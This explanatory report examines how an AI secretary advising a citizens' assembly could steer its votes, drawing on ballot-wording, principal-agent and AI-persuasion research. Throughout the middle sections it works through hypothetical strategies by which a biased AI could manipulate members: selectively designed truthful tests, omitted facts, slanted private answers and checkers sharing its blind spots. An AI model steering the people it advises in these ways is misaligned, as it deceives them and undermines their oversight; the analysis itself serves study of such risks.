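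A clerical failure in California's 2010 election allowed a test of ballot wording with real votes. Courts had ordered changes to the wording of two propositions, but Fresno County did not make them, so its voters read different text from everyone else in the state. Binder, Childers and Johnson (2015), in *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior*, found that the wording affected the vote on Proposition 22, an obscure measure about the allocation of tax revenue, but had no statistically significant effect on Proposition 23, a heavily contested attempt to overturn the state's global-warming law. Data from one county cannot rule out a small effect on Proposition 23, but the pattern fits Burnett's result.

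Voting experience may protect people against framing less than knowledge of the issue does. Lucas cites a 2021 study by Ted Rossier in which experienced voters were no more immune to framing than inexperienced ones. Rossier's evidence on the size of the effect was mixed, as support fell drastically in one sample but the result in another was inconclusive.

It is also unclear whether plain language helps a measure pass. The University of Florida's *Yes, No, or No Idea?* describes a study of 40 little-known ballot items, in which people were more likely to support items that used familiar words. People who did not understand an item tended to oppose it or abstain. But Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, examined 800 measures and found that those with more complex language were somewhat more likely to pass. Both studies compared different measures, so differences in their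 content could explain either result.

It is hard to prove that wording decided a vote. In April 2026, Virginia asked voters to allow new congressional districts "to restore fairness in the upcoming elections". The amendment won by fewer than 90,000 votes out of more than three million, and Morley (2026), a law professor, argues that the phrase could plausibly have made the difference. About 1.5% of voters changing sides would have reversed the result. (The state's highest court later annulled it because the legislature had not followed the proper procedure.) Burnett told Lucas that it would be safe to infer that language matters when a vote is close, but this seems too strong. A close result shows that a small effect would have been enough, not that there was one, and voters in a bitter fight over electoral districts had plenty of other information.

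According to the Hoover Institution's *Proposition Lab* (2026), California's attorney general changed the title of Proposition 39, a voter identification measure, over the summer from "Establishes Additional Voter Identification and Citizenship Verification Requirements" to "Prohibits Citizens from Voting ...". A court found the new title "sufficient". In November, with about half the votes counted, the measure was losing by 60% to 40%, as the ACLU of Northern California's *California Voters Reject MAGA-backed Proposition 39* (2026) reports. The old title would have had to switch more than ten in every hundred voters to yes to reverse that result. Hastings and Cann's titles had an effect that large, but on people who had not lived through a campaign.

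### The order of the options

When everyone votes once, on the same list, the option at the top has an advantage, because a person who does not know the options may start there and settle for the first acceptable one. This effect is separate from any effect of the order of votes.

The best evidence on option order comes from elections in American states that rotate or randomise the order of names on the ballot, which lets researchers compare the same candidate's vote in different positions. Miller and Krosnick (1998), in *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes*, examined 118 races in Ohio. Order had a detectable effect in 48% of them, and it nearly always helped the candidate at the top, by 2.5 percentage points on average. The advantage was larger where the ballot did not show the candidates' parties and where the race had received little publicity.

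Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, used California's alphabet lottery, which draws a random order of letters for each election to order the names on the ballot. In general elections, being listed first made no significant difference to major-party candidates, but it helped minor-party candidates and candidates for nonpartisan offices. In primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party and party labels can't help voters choose between them, it helped all candidates. Ho and Imai estimate that order may have changed the winner in about 9% of the primaries.

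The difference in ballot-order effects between famous and obscure contests is even larger in Texas. *The Ballot Order Effect Is Huge* (Grant, 2017) studied 24 statewide primary and runoff contests from 2014. Moving from last place to first on the ballot raised a candidate's vote share by nearly ten points in judicial and other little-known races, but by much less in the few races that voters knew well.

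These are votes for people, and votes on policy may work differently. Members can tell from the names what homes, a park and a clinic are. If the secretary instead listed 20 contractors for the building work, members would learn less from the names, more like a Texan choosing a judge.

### Defaults

A default is what a person gets without making an active choice. People may stick with it because switching takes effort, because they read it as a recommendation, or because they feel they already have it and would lose it by switching.

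Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019), in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions*, combined 58 studies of defaults with more than 73,000 participants. Defaults had an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. By a common conversion, that is like raising the share of people who end up with an option from about 35% to 65%, far more than any wording effect above. The results varied a lot, and two studies found the opposite effect. Defaults had a stronger effect when people took them as advice or as the status quo.

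Almost all of this evidence is about individual choices, and only part of it applies to voting. Much of a default's effect on individuals may come from the effort of choosing. For example, an employee who ignores the pension form is enrolled in the default scheme. In an ordinary majority vote, that effort gives the status quo no direct advantage, because when someone doesn't vote, the other voters decide the result.

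The other two mechanisms can still operate, and there is evidence of this from ballots. Barber, Gordon and colleagues (*Status Quo Bias in Ballot Wording*) tested how much voters favour what they take to be the status quo by randomly varying the wording of five policies affecting the rights of minorities. The changes in wording shifted support by 5 to 8 percentage points and affected the least informed people most. Fatigue seems to help the status quo as well. Augenblick and Nicholson (*Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour*, 2016) compared Californians who saw the same contest at different points on the ballot. The more decisions people had already made, the more often they abstained or chose the status quo. Augenblick and Nicholson estimate that 6% of the propositions in their data failed because of this fatigue.

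Some procedures count silence as a vote, and the evidence on individuals is much more relevant to these. Suppose the secretary announces that a plan will go ahead unless 50 of the 99 members object by Friday. If 60 members dislike the plan and three quarters of them object, there are 45 objections and the plan goes ahead. In an ordinary vote with the same turnout on both sides, it would lose. This kind of default changes the result because some members don't respond, whereas a bad fallback used as a bargaining tool influences voters who think carefully about it.

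### How close must the assembly's vote be?

In an assembly of 99, one percentage point is almost exactly one member. An option needs 50 votes to win a contest between two options, so it is easy to work out which results a given wording effect could reverse.

| Source of the shift | Members who change sides | Widest win it could reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Adding "or disagree" to the Scottish question (possibly chance) | 2 | 51 to 48 |
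| Status quo wording, lower estimate from Barber and colleagues | 5 | 54 to 45 |
| Status quo wording, upper estimate | 8 | 57 to 42 |
| Hastings and Cann's two marriage titles | 12 | 61 to 38 |

Wording alone would probably not swing the 17 members needed to reverse one of the depot votes. The members have also spent weeks on the subject, which should make them more like the voters on Proposition 23 than like people reading a title for the first time. But the information that weakened the effect of wording in Burnett's experiment came from interest groups with known positions, whereas the assembly may hear only from the secretary. In that case, the same system would write both the question and the briefing meant to keep the question's wording from swaying members.

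A small lean also matters more over many votes. Suppose the secretary's wording always gains five members for the cheaper option. If that option would otherwise be equally likely to have any number of supporters from 0 to 99, the wording would change the result whenever that number was from 45 to 49, or in one vote out of 20. This would happen more often if most questions that reach the assembly divide people evenly.

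## How can an adviser who knows more steer those it advises?

The secretary also writes the briefing, and the members depend on it for facts that few of them could check. Economists call this information asymmetry, which means that one side knows something relevant to a decision that the other doesn't. Legislatures have long faced it, because they vote on programmes that officials understand much better than they do. An AI that advises an assembly is in a similar position to those officials.

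### Officials and the politicians they serve

The sociologist Max Weber described this problem in the early twentieth century, in an essay that appears in *Theoretical Genealogies*. Weber argued that whoever holds political power, whether a king or a people with the right to hold referendums, faces trained officials as a "dilettante" faces an expert. Officials add to their advantage by keeping what they know secret, and they resist parliamentary investigations because a poorly informed parliament has less power over them. Weber thought an absolute monarch could be weaker against officials than a constitutional one, because an absolute monarch hears only from the officials themselves, without the public criticism that can inform a constitutional monarch.

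*The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (Niskanen, 1968) models this relationship. In the model, officials want the largest budget they can get, and they offer the legislature a whole programme for a single sum. As with Oregon's school budgets, a bad fallback helps them, because the legislature's only alternative is no programme at all. The officials are also the only people who know what the programme costs. In one of Niskanen's examples, a bureau supplies 167 units of a service on a budget of 19,444. The service is worth exactly that much to the public, so the public gains nothing. The best amount would have been half as much, because 83 units are worth about 5,200 more than they cost. The bureau wastes no money, so auditors checking its efficiency would find nothing wrong.

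Niskanen later changed the model. In the 1975 version, according to Weimer's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013), officials can't take home what they save, so they prefer a budget with some slack, which makes their work easier. Niskanen also accepted that some officials are zealots for their bureau's work. Weimer calls the evidence for the theory mixed. *Budget Maximizing Governmental Agencies* (1981) presents the first direct tests, which found no support for either of two sets of predictions.

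Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, made a more basic correction to Niskanen's model, in which the legislature tells the bureau the most it would pay for each level of service and then lets the bureau choose. They considered a legislature that keeps this information to itself and makes the bureau go first, by listing how much it would supply at each price per unit. The bureau then does best to reveal its true average costs, because overstating them means promising less at every price and getting a smaller budget, while understating them means promising more than it can deliver. In Niskanen's example, the legislature would now choose the 83 units that are best for the public.

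This remedy would be hard to use on an AI secretary that has talked to every member in private, because it would already know what they are willing to pay.

### Advice that nobody can check

Unlike a bureau, which eventually has to deliver something, an adviser may offer only words. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) examines how much an adviser can tell a listener when the two want different things and both know it. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk, because every message is equally easy for the adviser to send and the listener can't verify any of them.

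Suppose the depot needs repairs that cost somewhere between nothing and £10 million, with every amount equally likely. Only the secretary knows the figure. The members want to spend exactly what the repairs cost, and the secretary wants to spend £1 million more. For both, spending that is twice as far from the amount they want is four times as bad. If the £10 million range is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the secretary's bias is 0.1.

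If the members believed any figure they heard, the secretary would add £1 million to the true one. Members who expected this would subtract £1 million, the secretary would add more, and members could no longer learn anything from exact figures. A vaguer message can still be informative. Suppose the secretary says only whether the repairs are small or large, with £3 million as the dividing line.

1. On hearing "small", the members infer a need between nothing and £3 million and spend the midpoint, £1.5 million. On hearing "large", they spend £6.5 million.
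2. If the true need is exactly £3 million, the secretary would like to spend £4 million. Both amounts miss this by £2.5 million, so it doesn't mind which message it sends.
3. If the need is lower, it prefers the members to spend £1.5 million, and if the need is higher, it prefers £6.5 million. It therefore has no reason to lie, and the members can believe it.

A line at £5 million would fail. If the true need were £4.5 million, the secretary would want to spend £5.5 million and could get closer to that by saying "large".

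*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) derives the general condition for this version of the model: each range must be longer than the one below it by four times the bias. With a bias of £1 million, two ranges of £3 million and £7 million fit. Three ranges do not fit, because even if the first had no length, the other two would need £4 million and £8 million, which is more than the £10 million available. With a bias of £2.5 million or more, there is no room for a second range, so the members learn nothing.

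On average the members still spend £5 million, the same as if they knew the truth. A bias they know about therefore doesn't get the secretary bigger budgets. It only makes the advice less useful, which is worse for the secretary too. The secretary would do better if it could prove that it always gave the exact figure. Spending would then miss its ideal by £1 million each time, compared with typically about £2 million under the two-message arrangement. But if the members don't know about the bias and take each figure at face value, they spend £1 million too much every time. This probably better describes a bias that training produced and nobody has noticed.

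Evidence can make the secretary more forthcoming. *Cheap Talk* (Sobel, 2007) considers an adviser who wants a higher figure and can prove that the need is at least as large as it claims, provided that is true, for instance with builders' quotes. A secretary that knows of a £10 million need will prove it. The members will then take silence to mean that the need is lower, so a secretary that knows of a £9 million need will prove that as well, and so on down. The secretary therefore reveals the need, whatever its size, even though no rule requires disclosure. But if the members think it might not have asked the builders for quotes, they can infer much less from its silence.

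### Steering with true results

A ban on lying would stop the secretary from inflating a figure, but the secretary would still have a lot of influence if it could choose what to investigate. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow explained why in a 2011 model that economists call Bayesian persuasion.

Suppose the members think there is a 30% chance that a plan is good, and will approve it if they think the chance is at least 50%. The secretary wants approval whether or not the plan is good. It doesn't know which it is, but it can choose a test, and it must report the result truthfully. The members know how the test works. The secretary's best choice is a test that every good plan passes, along with three in seven of the bad ones. Out of 100 such plans, the results would be:

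| | Good plans | Bad plans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Fail | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Half of the plans that pass are good, so the members approve every plan that passes. They approve 60% of plans although they know that 70% are bad. No other test could get the secretary more approvals, because at least half of the approved plans must be good and only 30% of all plans are. The members would approve nothing without a test, and 30% of plans with a perfect one.

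The members get no benefit from the secretary's test if they consider both kinds of mistake equally bad, because it leads them to approve 30 bad plans instead of turning down 30 good ones.

The secretary can steer the members because it must report results truthfully, which gives them a reason to believe it. Wolitzky points out that an adviser who always wants the same answer conveys nothing if it is free to lie, so without this duty the secretary would never win approval. The duty raises its success rate from zero to 60%.

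In the model, the secretary can choose any test, but real tests are more limited. An AI that forecasts a plan's effects with a computer model might come close to that freedom, because it has many settings to choose from. The secretary also has to know what the members believe. If they started out thinking a plan had a 29% chance of being good, instead of 30%, a pass would raise that to just under 50% and they would reject every plan. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a version in which a prosecutor does not know the judge's starting belief. A cautious secretary could let only 20 of the 70 bad plans pass. It would then win approval half the time, and the test would still work on members who started as low as 23%.

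Members who misunderstand how the secretary chose its evidence are easier to steer. Suppose a test gives the right answer 80% of the time for good and bad plans alike. The secretary runs it five times and, if the plan ever passes, truthfully reports one pass. A bad plan passes at least once 67% of the time. Members who think there was only one test put the chance that the plan is good at 63% and approve it. The secretary gets 77% of plans approved, but only 39% of those are good.

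### Different facts for different majorities

An adviser to several voters can persuade different ones each time. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) gives an example with three voters, who could be the assembly's three blocs. Under a proposed plan, one bloc would gain 1.1 and the other two would lose 1 each, and each bloc is equally likely to be the one that gains. Before any investigation, each bloc expects to lose 0.3, so all three would reject the plan. If everyone knew which bloc would gain, the other two would reject it.

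The secretary can nevertheless get the plan through every time by naming one of the losers. Suppose it reports, truthfully, that the park bloc will lose. The other two blocs now each have an even chance of winning, so the plan is worth 0.05 on average to each of them, and they outvote the park bloc by 66 to 33. There is always a loser to name, so the plan always passes, and each bloc loses 0.3 on average, as it expected before the report.

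Alonso and Câmara prove that under simple majority rule, a politician who designs the test in this way never makes a majority of voters better off and can make a majority worse off, even when all the voters would agree if they knew the truth. Under a unanimity rule, the politician has to persuade everyone, and no voter is worse off than without the test.

A supermajority rule can also help when voters agree about what would make a plan better, because it leaves the decision to a more sceptical voter. If that voter needs to be 75% sure that a plan is good, the secretary's best test in the earlier example lets through 10 bad plans instead of 30. But requiring more votes can block plans that most voters would want, so the benefit depends on how much the better information is worth to them.

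The members could instead promise to reject any plan that has not had a conclusive test. Alonso and Câmara doubt that the promise would hold, since a majority that saw strong but imperfect evidence would want to approve the plan. They also show that a politician who can freely choose an endorser does just as well with an endorsement as with a test. The ideal endorser favours the plan less than the politician does but more than the voters do. A secretary that decides which experts address the assembly could look for the same kind of expert.

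### Why do legislatures still delegate?

Legislators know that officials have their own aims, but they would often do worse by ignoring the officials' advice. In the repair example, the members' typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is £2.9 million if they decide without advice and £1.8 million if they listen to the secretary's two messages. If they let the secretary set the budget, they overspend by £1 million every time, a smaller error than in either other case. An assembly that cares only about the repair budget would therefore let the secretary decide, even knowing that the secretary is biased.

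Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel argued in 1987 that a legislature may also have to reward expertise to get it. Mastering a subject takes time and effort, and a committee may not bother if the whole chamber can learn what it knows from its bill and then rewrite the bill. A chamber that limits its own right to amend bills gets ones that lean towards the committee's wishes but rest on better information. This argument is weaker for an AI secretary, because the city pays for its expertise directly and doesn't need to offer it influence as well.

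Legislators can monitor the officials they delegate to, but monitoring takes time. adambrown.info's *Bureaucrats and Politicians*, a summary of Niskanen's 1975 article, explains that they will do it only as long as it is worth the effort. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz argued in 1984 that the US Congress therefore relies less on "police patrols", its own routine inspections, than on "fire alarms". Congress gives citizens and interest groups the means to examine what agencies do, to complain and to sue, and it steps in when they do. This works well when an agency's decision hurts somebody who notices, but less well when a briefing leaves out a fact, because the people who would object may never learn of it.

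Legislatures also employ their own experts, such as those at the Congressional Budget Office in the United States and the House of Commons Library in Britain. The 2003 Medicare vote shows both the value and the limits of such an office.

Congress was considering a prescription drug benefit for Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would cost $395 billion over ten years. A group of conservative Republicans had said they would oppose a bill that cost more than $400 billion. Medicare's chief actuary, Richard Foster, had produced estimates more than $100 billion higher than the Budget Office's, but Thomas Scully, who ran the agency in charge of Medicare, threatened to punish him if he gave them to members of Congress. The House passed the bill by 220 votes to 215, and about two months later the administration announced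 that it expected the benefit to cost $534 billion. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the law had barred the agency from paying Scully while he was silencing Foster.

The bill would have failed if three members had changed sides, so Foster's estimate could plausibly have stopped it. Nobody can be sure, because the Congressional Budget Office stood by its lower figure, and the benefit eventually cost less than either forecast. Still, members voted without knowing that the agency's own expert disagreed with the figure in front of them, and keeping them unaware did not require giving them a false number.

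### How far does the comparison with officials go?

An AI secretary has the same advantages as Weber's officials, and its lead in knowledge could become much larger. Suppose the repairs could cost up to £100 million instead of £10 million, and the secretary still wants to overspend by only £1 million. Up to seven different messages can now carry information, because the bias is small compared with what the members don't know. But the members' typical error rises to £5.7 million, while if they let the secretary decide, they still overspend by only £1 million. The more an AI knows that the members don't, the stronger their reason to let it decide, even if its bias doesn't grow. They might keep voting but adopt its figure each time.

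Officials who mislead a legislature risk their jobs and reputations. An AI has no career to lose, although the company that supplies it may lose a contract. But the fear of losing a job can also make an official easier to silence, as Scully's threat to Foster showed. The operator of an AI secretary could keep a high estimate from the members without a threat, by instructing the AI to leave it out. Foster eventually told the public what had happened, which an AI that follows its instructions might not do.

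The best reason for optimism is that people can examine an AI in ways that they can't examine an official. They can read its instructions and records, and check whether it ran one test or five. They can also give identical copies of it the same question, changing only which plan the city's leaders are said to favour, and compare the answers. If such checks showed that the secretary always gave exact figures, they would provide the proof of honesty that both sides lacked in the repair example. These checks require access, so if the supplier treats the instructions and records as trade secrets, the members will find the AI as hard to check as Weber's secretive officials.

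A single model may also advise hundreds of assemblies. Human advisers in different towns have different biases, which partly cancel out across a country, while a bias in a shared model pushes every town the same way. The shared bias is easier to detect, because investigators can look for a pattern across hundreds of briefings. But the experts who check the briefing and the residents who might raise the alarm may use the same model too. If the secretary and a separate checker each independently overlook an important fact one time in five, both miss it one time in 25, but if they are copies of one model with the same blind spots, both miss it one time in five.

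## How far can conversation with AI change voters' minds?

Every member gets the same briefing, but the secretary also answers questions in private, where it can address each member's own doubts. Since 2024, researchers have run large experiments on how much such conversations change political opinions. Most tested chatbots that were told to persuade, which is how a campaigner might use AI, whereas a city would presumably tell its secretary to be neutral. The experiments still help to show how much a secretary that leaned towards one option would influence members, and what that influence would depend on.

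### Three elections and a ballot question

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, studied elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. They preregistered the experiments, committing to their main analyses in advance. In the American experiment, people rated their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). They wrote briefly about the policy or personal quality that mattered most to them, then exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for one of the candidates, chosen at random. Afterwards they rated their preference again.

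| Election | Participants | Gap between the two groups afterwards (95% interval) | Gap when the AI avoided facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 points (2.0 to 3.7) | no such test |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 points (7.5 to 12.6) | about 4 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 points (6.7 to 13.2) | about 2 points |

Each gap compares people who heard the case for one candidate with people who heard the case for the other, so it combines two shifts in opposite directions. In the American conversations about policy, the AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris and likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*).

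People can move along the scale without changing their vote. In the study's peer review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Rand, 2025), a referee pointed out that a supporter who moves from 100 to 98 has conceded very little. But the conversations also affected how people said they would vote. Americans who talked to the pro-Harris AI were 3 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her than those who talked to the pro-Trump AI, and the equivalent differences in Canada were 8 and 10 points. For comparison, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one point.

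The effects were largest in Massachusetts, where about 500 people discussed a ballot question on legalising psychedelic drugs. Among people without a strong view, those who talked to an AI arguing for legalisation were 23 points more favourable afterwards than those who talked to an AI arguing against it. Strong opponents became 15 points more favourable than similar people in a control group, and strong supporters became 6 points less favourable. Ballot wording similarly has larger effects on people who know little about the issue. Few Americans had thought much about psychedelics, whereas most had made up their minds about Trump. The bus depot is probably more like the psychedelics question, at least in the assembly's first weeks.

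Lin and colleagues contacted the American participants again more than a month later and concluded that about a third of the change had lasted. They based this on how well each person's immediate change predicted their later change. Comparing the two groups directly is a stronger test because assignment to them was random. By that test, 26% of the effect on candidate preference remained, which was too little to distinguish from zero.

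### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied which features of an AI system make it persuasive. They ran three experiments with a total of 76,977 adults in Britain. Participants talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. They then rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

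| Change to the AI | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 points |
| Picking each reply for its predicted persuasiveness (open models) | 2.3 points |
| The same method applied to leading companies' models | 0.6 points |
| Telling the AI to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
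| Giving the AI information about the user | 0.4 points |

The two versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, differed only in post-training, the stage that turns a text-predicting model into a usable assistant. The difference in persuasiveness between them was larger than the expected gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. A supplier's routine update could therefore make a secretary noticeably more persuasive, even if the city hadn't changed its instructions.

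The researchers trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model, which anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as the older GPT-4o. The largest gain from any persuasion training was 51%. Training models to imitate successful conversations had no reliable effect on persuasion.

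Facts seem to explain much of the difference between systems. Telling the AI to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade, while some well-known techniques, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, worked less well than the simple instruction. On average, each additional factual claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. This is a correlation, but Lin and colleagues tested the importance of facts directly. When they told the AI to avoid facts, its persuasive effect fell by more than half in both Canada and Poland.

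Personalisation mattered much less than many people had feared. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, and found no clear advantage for interaction either. But Hackenburg and colleagues, with a much larger sample, found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. If their result is right, the secretary's private answers could influence members more than its written briefing does.

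### Does persuasion come at the cost of accuracy?

The researchers also checked 466,769 of the chatbots' claims, using an AI model with web search whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But the changes that made the chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When GPT-4o (the March 2025 version) was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

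Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining all the most persuasive settings. The AI would move people by 16 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 27. It would make about 22 factual claims per conversation, of which six or seven (30%) would be inaccurate. The average system in the experiments made between five and six claims, of which about one (16%) was inaccurate.

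The inaccurate claims were probably a by-product of saying so much, and not what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. In the Massachusetts experiment, where the effects were largest, the median accuracy score was 90 out of 100, and the two sides' claims were about equally accurate. Requiring a secretary to tell the truth would therefore leave it with much of its power to persuade. (Whether persuading people with true claims can count as manipulation is a separate question.)

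One side of an argument can also be less accurate than the other without anyone intending it. In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, claims for Trump scored 22.5 points lower on accuracy than claims for Harris, although the researchers had tried to make both as factual as possible. Twelve other models showed a gap in the same direction. The scores partly reflect one-sidedness rather than falsehood. For example, one passage praising Harris's transparency scored zero, largely because the checking model rated it subjective and biased. Still, a secretary could have a similar problem if its sources were good on housing and poor on clinics.

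### Newer models and longer follow-ups

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments that compared skilled people with AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. Companies have since released more capable models. The skilled people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped to choose the issues and had about eight hours of paid time to prepare. The AI moved participants' views by about 13 points, and the debaters moved them by about 8. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI's average.

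The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. People were also poor at noticing errors. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether the listener thought their partner had made things up.

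The experiments also tested real behaviour, though with little at stake. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

These effects faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Conversations with the AI or with humans also had no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. In the 2025 experiments, about 40% of the effect remained after one month.

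How much a conversation persuades voters may also depend on which model an organisation chooses. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared models on immigration and the minimum wage, and found that Anthropic's Claude models tended to persuade more than those of OpenAI, Google or xAI.

### What if the AI is supposed to be helping?

All these chatbots were trying to win an argument. The closest evidence on an assistant that gives slanted help comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built their own chatbot and paid people to use it for everyday tasks. In one test, they asked users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to give some users a balanced account and others a more positive one. The slant moved opinions by 0.17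 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and 0.10 remained three weeks later.

This is close to what would happen if a member asked the secretary about the clinic and got an answer that favoured it. But the chatbot's slant came from its instructions. A slant that came from training might be weaker, or might appear only on some questions.

The effect in the main experiment was much smaller. For eight weeks, the chatbot tried to argue covertly against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against the user's view moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the researchers estimated that the open argument would change 21 votes in 100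 and the covert campaign about one. The estimate for the covert campaign was small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

One reason was that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw it do so. But even users who saw the arguments changed their views much less than those who had the open conversation, probably because passing remarks contained fewer facts. When the covert chatbot mentioned basic income, it typically wrote about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

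An assembly would not have the first of these protections. Its members have to ask the secretary about the depot to do their job, so the secretary would have plenty of chances to influence them. They would also want full answers, which leave more room for a slant than a passing remark does.

Suspicion might give members some protection. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased. Velez and colleagues found that users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to call it biased, but trusted it as much as other users trusted theirs. A city that presents its secretary as neutral may reduce suspicion further. Lin and colleagues similarly told the American participants that the AI was "neutral and non-judgemental", although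 it had instructions to promote a candidate.

An AI can also take part in a political discussion without changing anyone's position. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, tested an assistant that suggested messages to people discussing a divisive issue. The assistant improved the conversations, according to the other participants, but didn't change either side's policy views. This result is reassuring about help with wording, but an assistant that answers factual questions has more opportunities to influence people.

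### How many members could the secretary win over?

If the secretary argued with each of the 66 members in a depot majority and had the same success as the open conversation about basic income, it would win over about 14 of them. It would need 17, so the majority would survive by 52 to 47. In the 2026 comparison with debaters, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, though some might have changed their answers anyway. At that rate, about 32 members would switch, more than enough to reverse the result. A slanted answer would probably win over fewer members than open argument, but it could still change a closer vote.

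These estimates assume that the members vote soon after the conversation. If they voted several months later, most of the effect would probably be gone, unless the secretary had kept talking to them. None of the experiments shows whether the effects of repeated, full-length conversations add up.

Most participants in these studies had agreed to take part in online research and talk to a chatbot. This is a serious limit for campaigners, because few people choose to talk to a chatbot about elections. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis that found elections and voting made up about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. The limit matters less for an assembly, whose members have already agreed to spend weeks on the subject.

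Other results mainly concern campaigners. A city has no reason to train its secretary to pick the most persuasive reply or to combine every persuasive setting, though a supplier with a stake in the result might. But the findings on routine updates, the unequal accuracy of claims and slanted answers could apply even to a secretary that nobody has told to persuade.

Another difference is that voters in an election hear from opposing campaigns, journalists and friends, while the experiments mostly measured the effect of one conversation that nobody rebutted. The results may therefore overstate what AI can achieve for campaigners. An assembly whose members get most of their information from the secretary would be closer to the experiments. Members do talk to each other, but if they have all received the same slanted answer, discussing it may only make them more confident in it.

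## Do AI mediators and summaries change what groups decide?

An AI that summarises a group's discussion or drafts a statement for everyone to endorse can influence the whole group at once, whereas a private conversation influences one member at a time. Researchers have tested AI systems in both roles, mostly with small groups of strangers typing to each other online.

AI may lead a group to agree more, to decide better, or to decide something different, and these effects are easy to confuse. Suppose the assembly would have chosen the park over the clinic by 66 to 33. If the secretary's summaries change the vote to 90 to 9, the members agree more, but the park is no better a choice than it was. If the clinic wins by 66 to 33 instead, the decision is different, but the level of agreement is the same. Judging whether the new decision is also better requires a standard that doesn't depend on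 the vote.

### How the Habermas Machine works

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is an AI mediator, meaning a system that runs a group's discussion or drafts statements for the group to endorse. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who stressed the role of communication in reaching agreement. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), several of whom helped build the system, describe how it works.

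1. Each member writes a short opinion on a question such as "Should we lower the voting age to 16?" The members never talk to each other directly.
2. A language model drafts many candidate group statements, for example 32. Each tries to express what the members could jointly accept.
3. A second model, called the reward model, reads each member's opinion and predicts how that member would rank the candidates.
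4. The system treats these predicted rankings as votes and holds a simulated election. The statements that do best go to the members, who rank them for real.
5. The members write critiques of the statement they ranked highest as a group.
6. The system drafts new statements using the opinions, the winning statement and the critiques. After another simulated election and another real ranking, the members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

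The process takes about 15 minutes per question. The researchers tested the system with parts removed and found that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements people endorsed. The reward model was small and fairly old, but it predicted people's rankings better than a much larger general-purpose model because the researchers had trained it on rankings from real participants.

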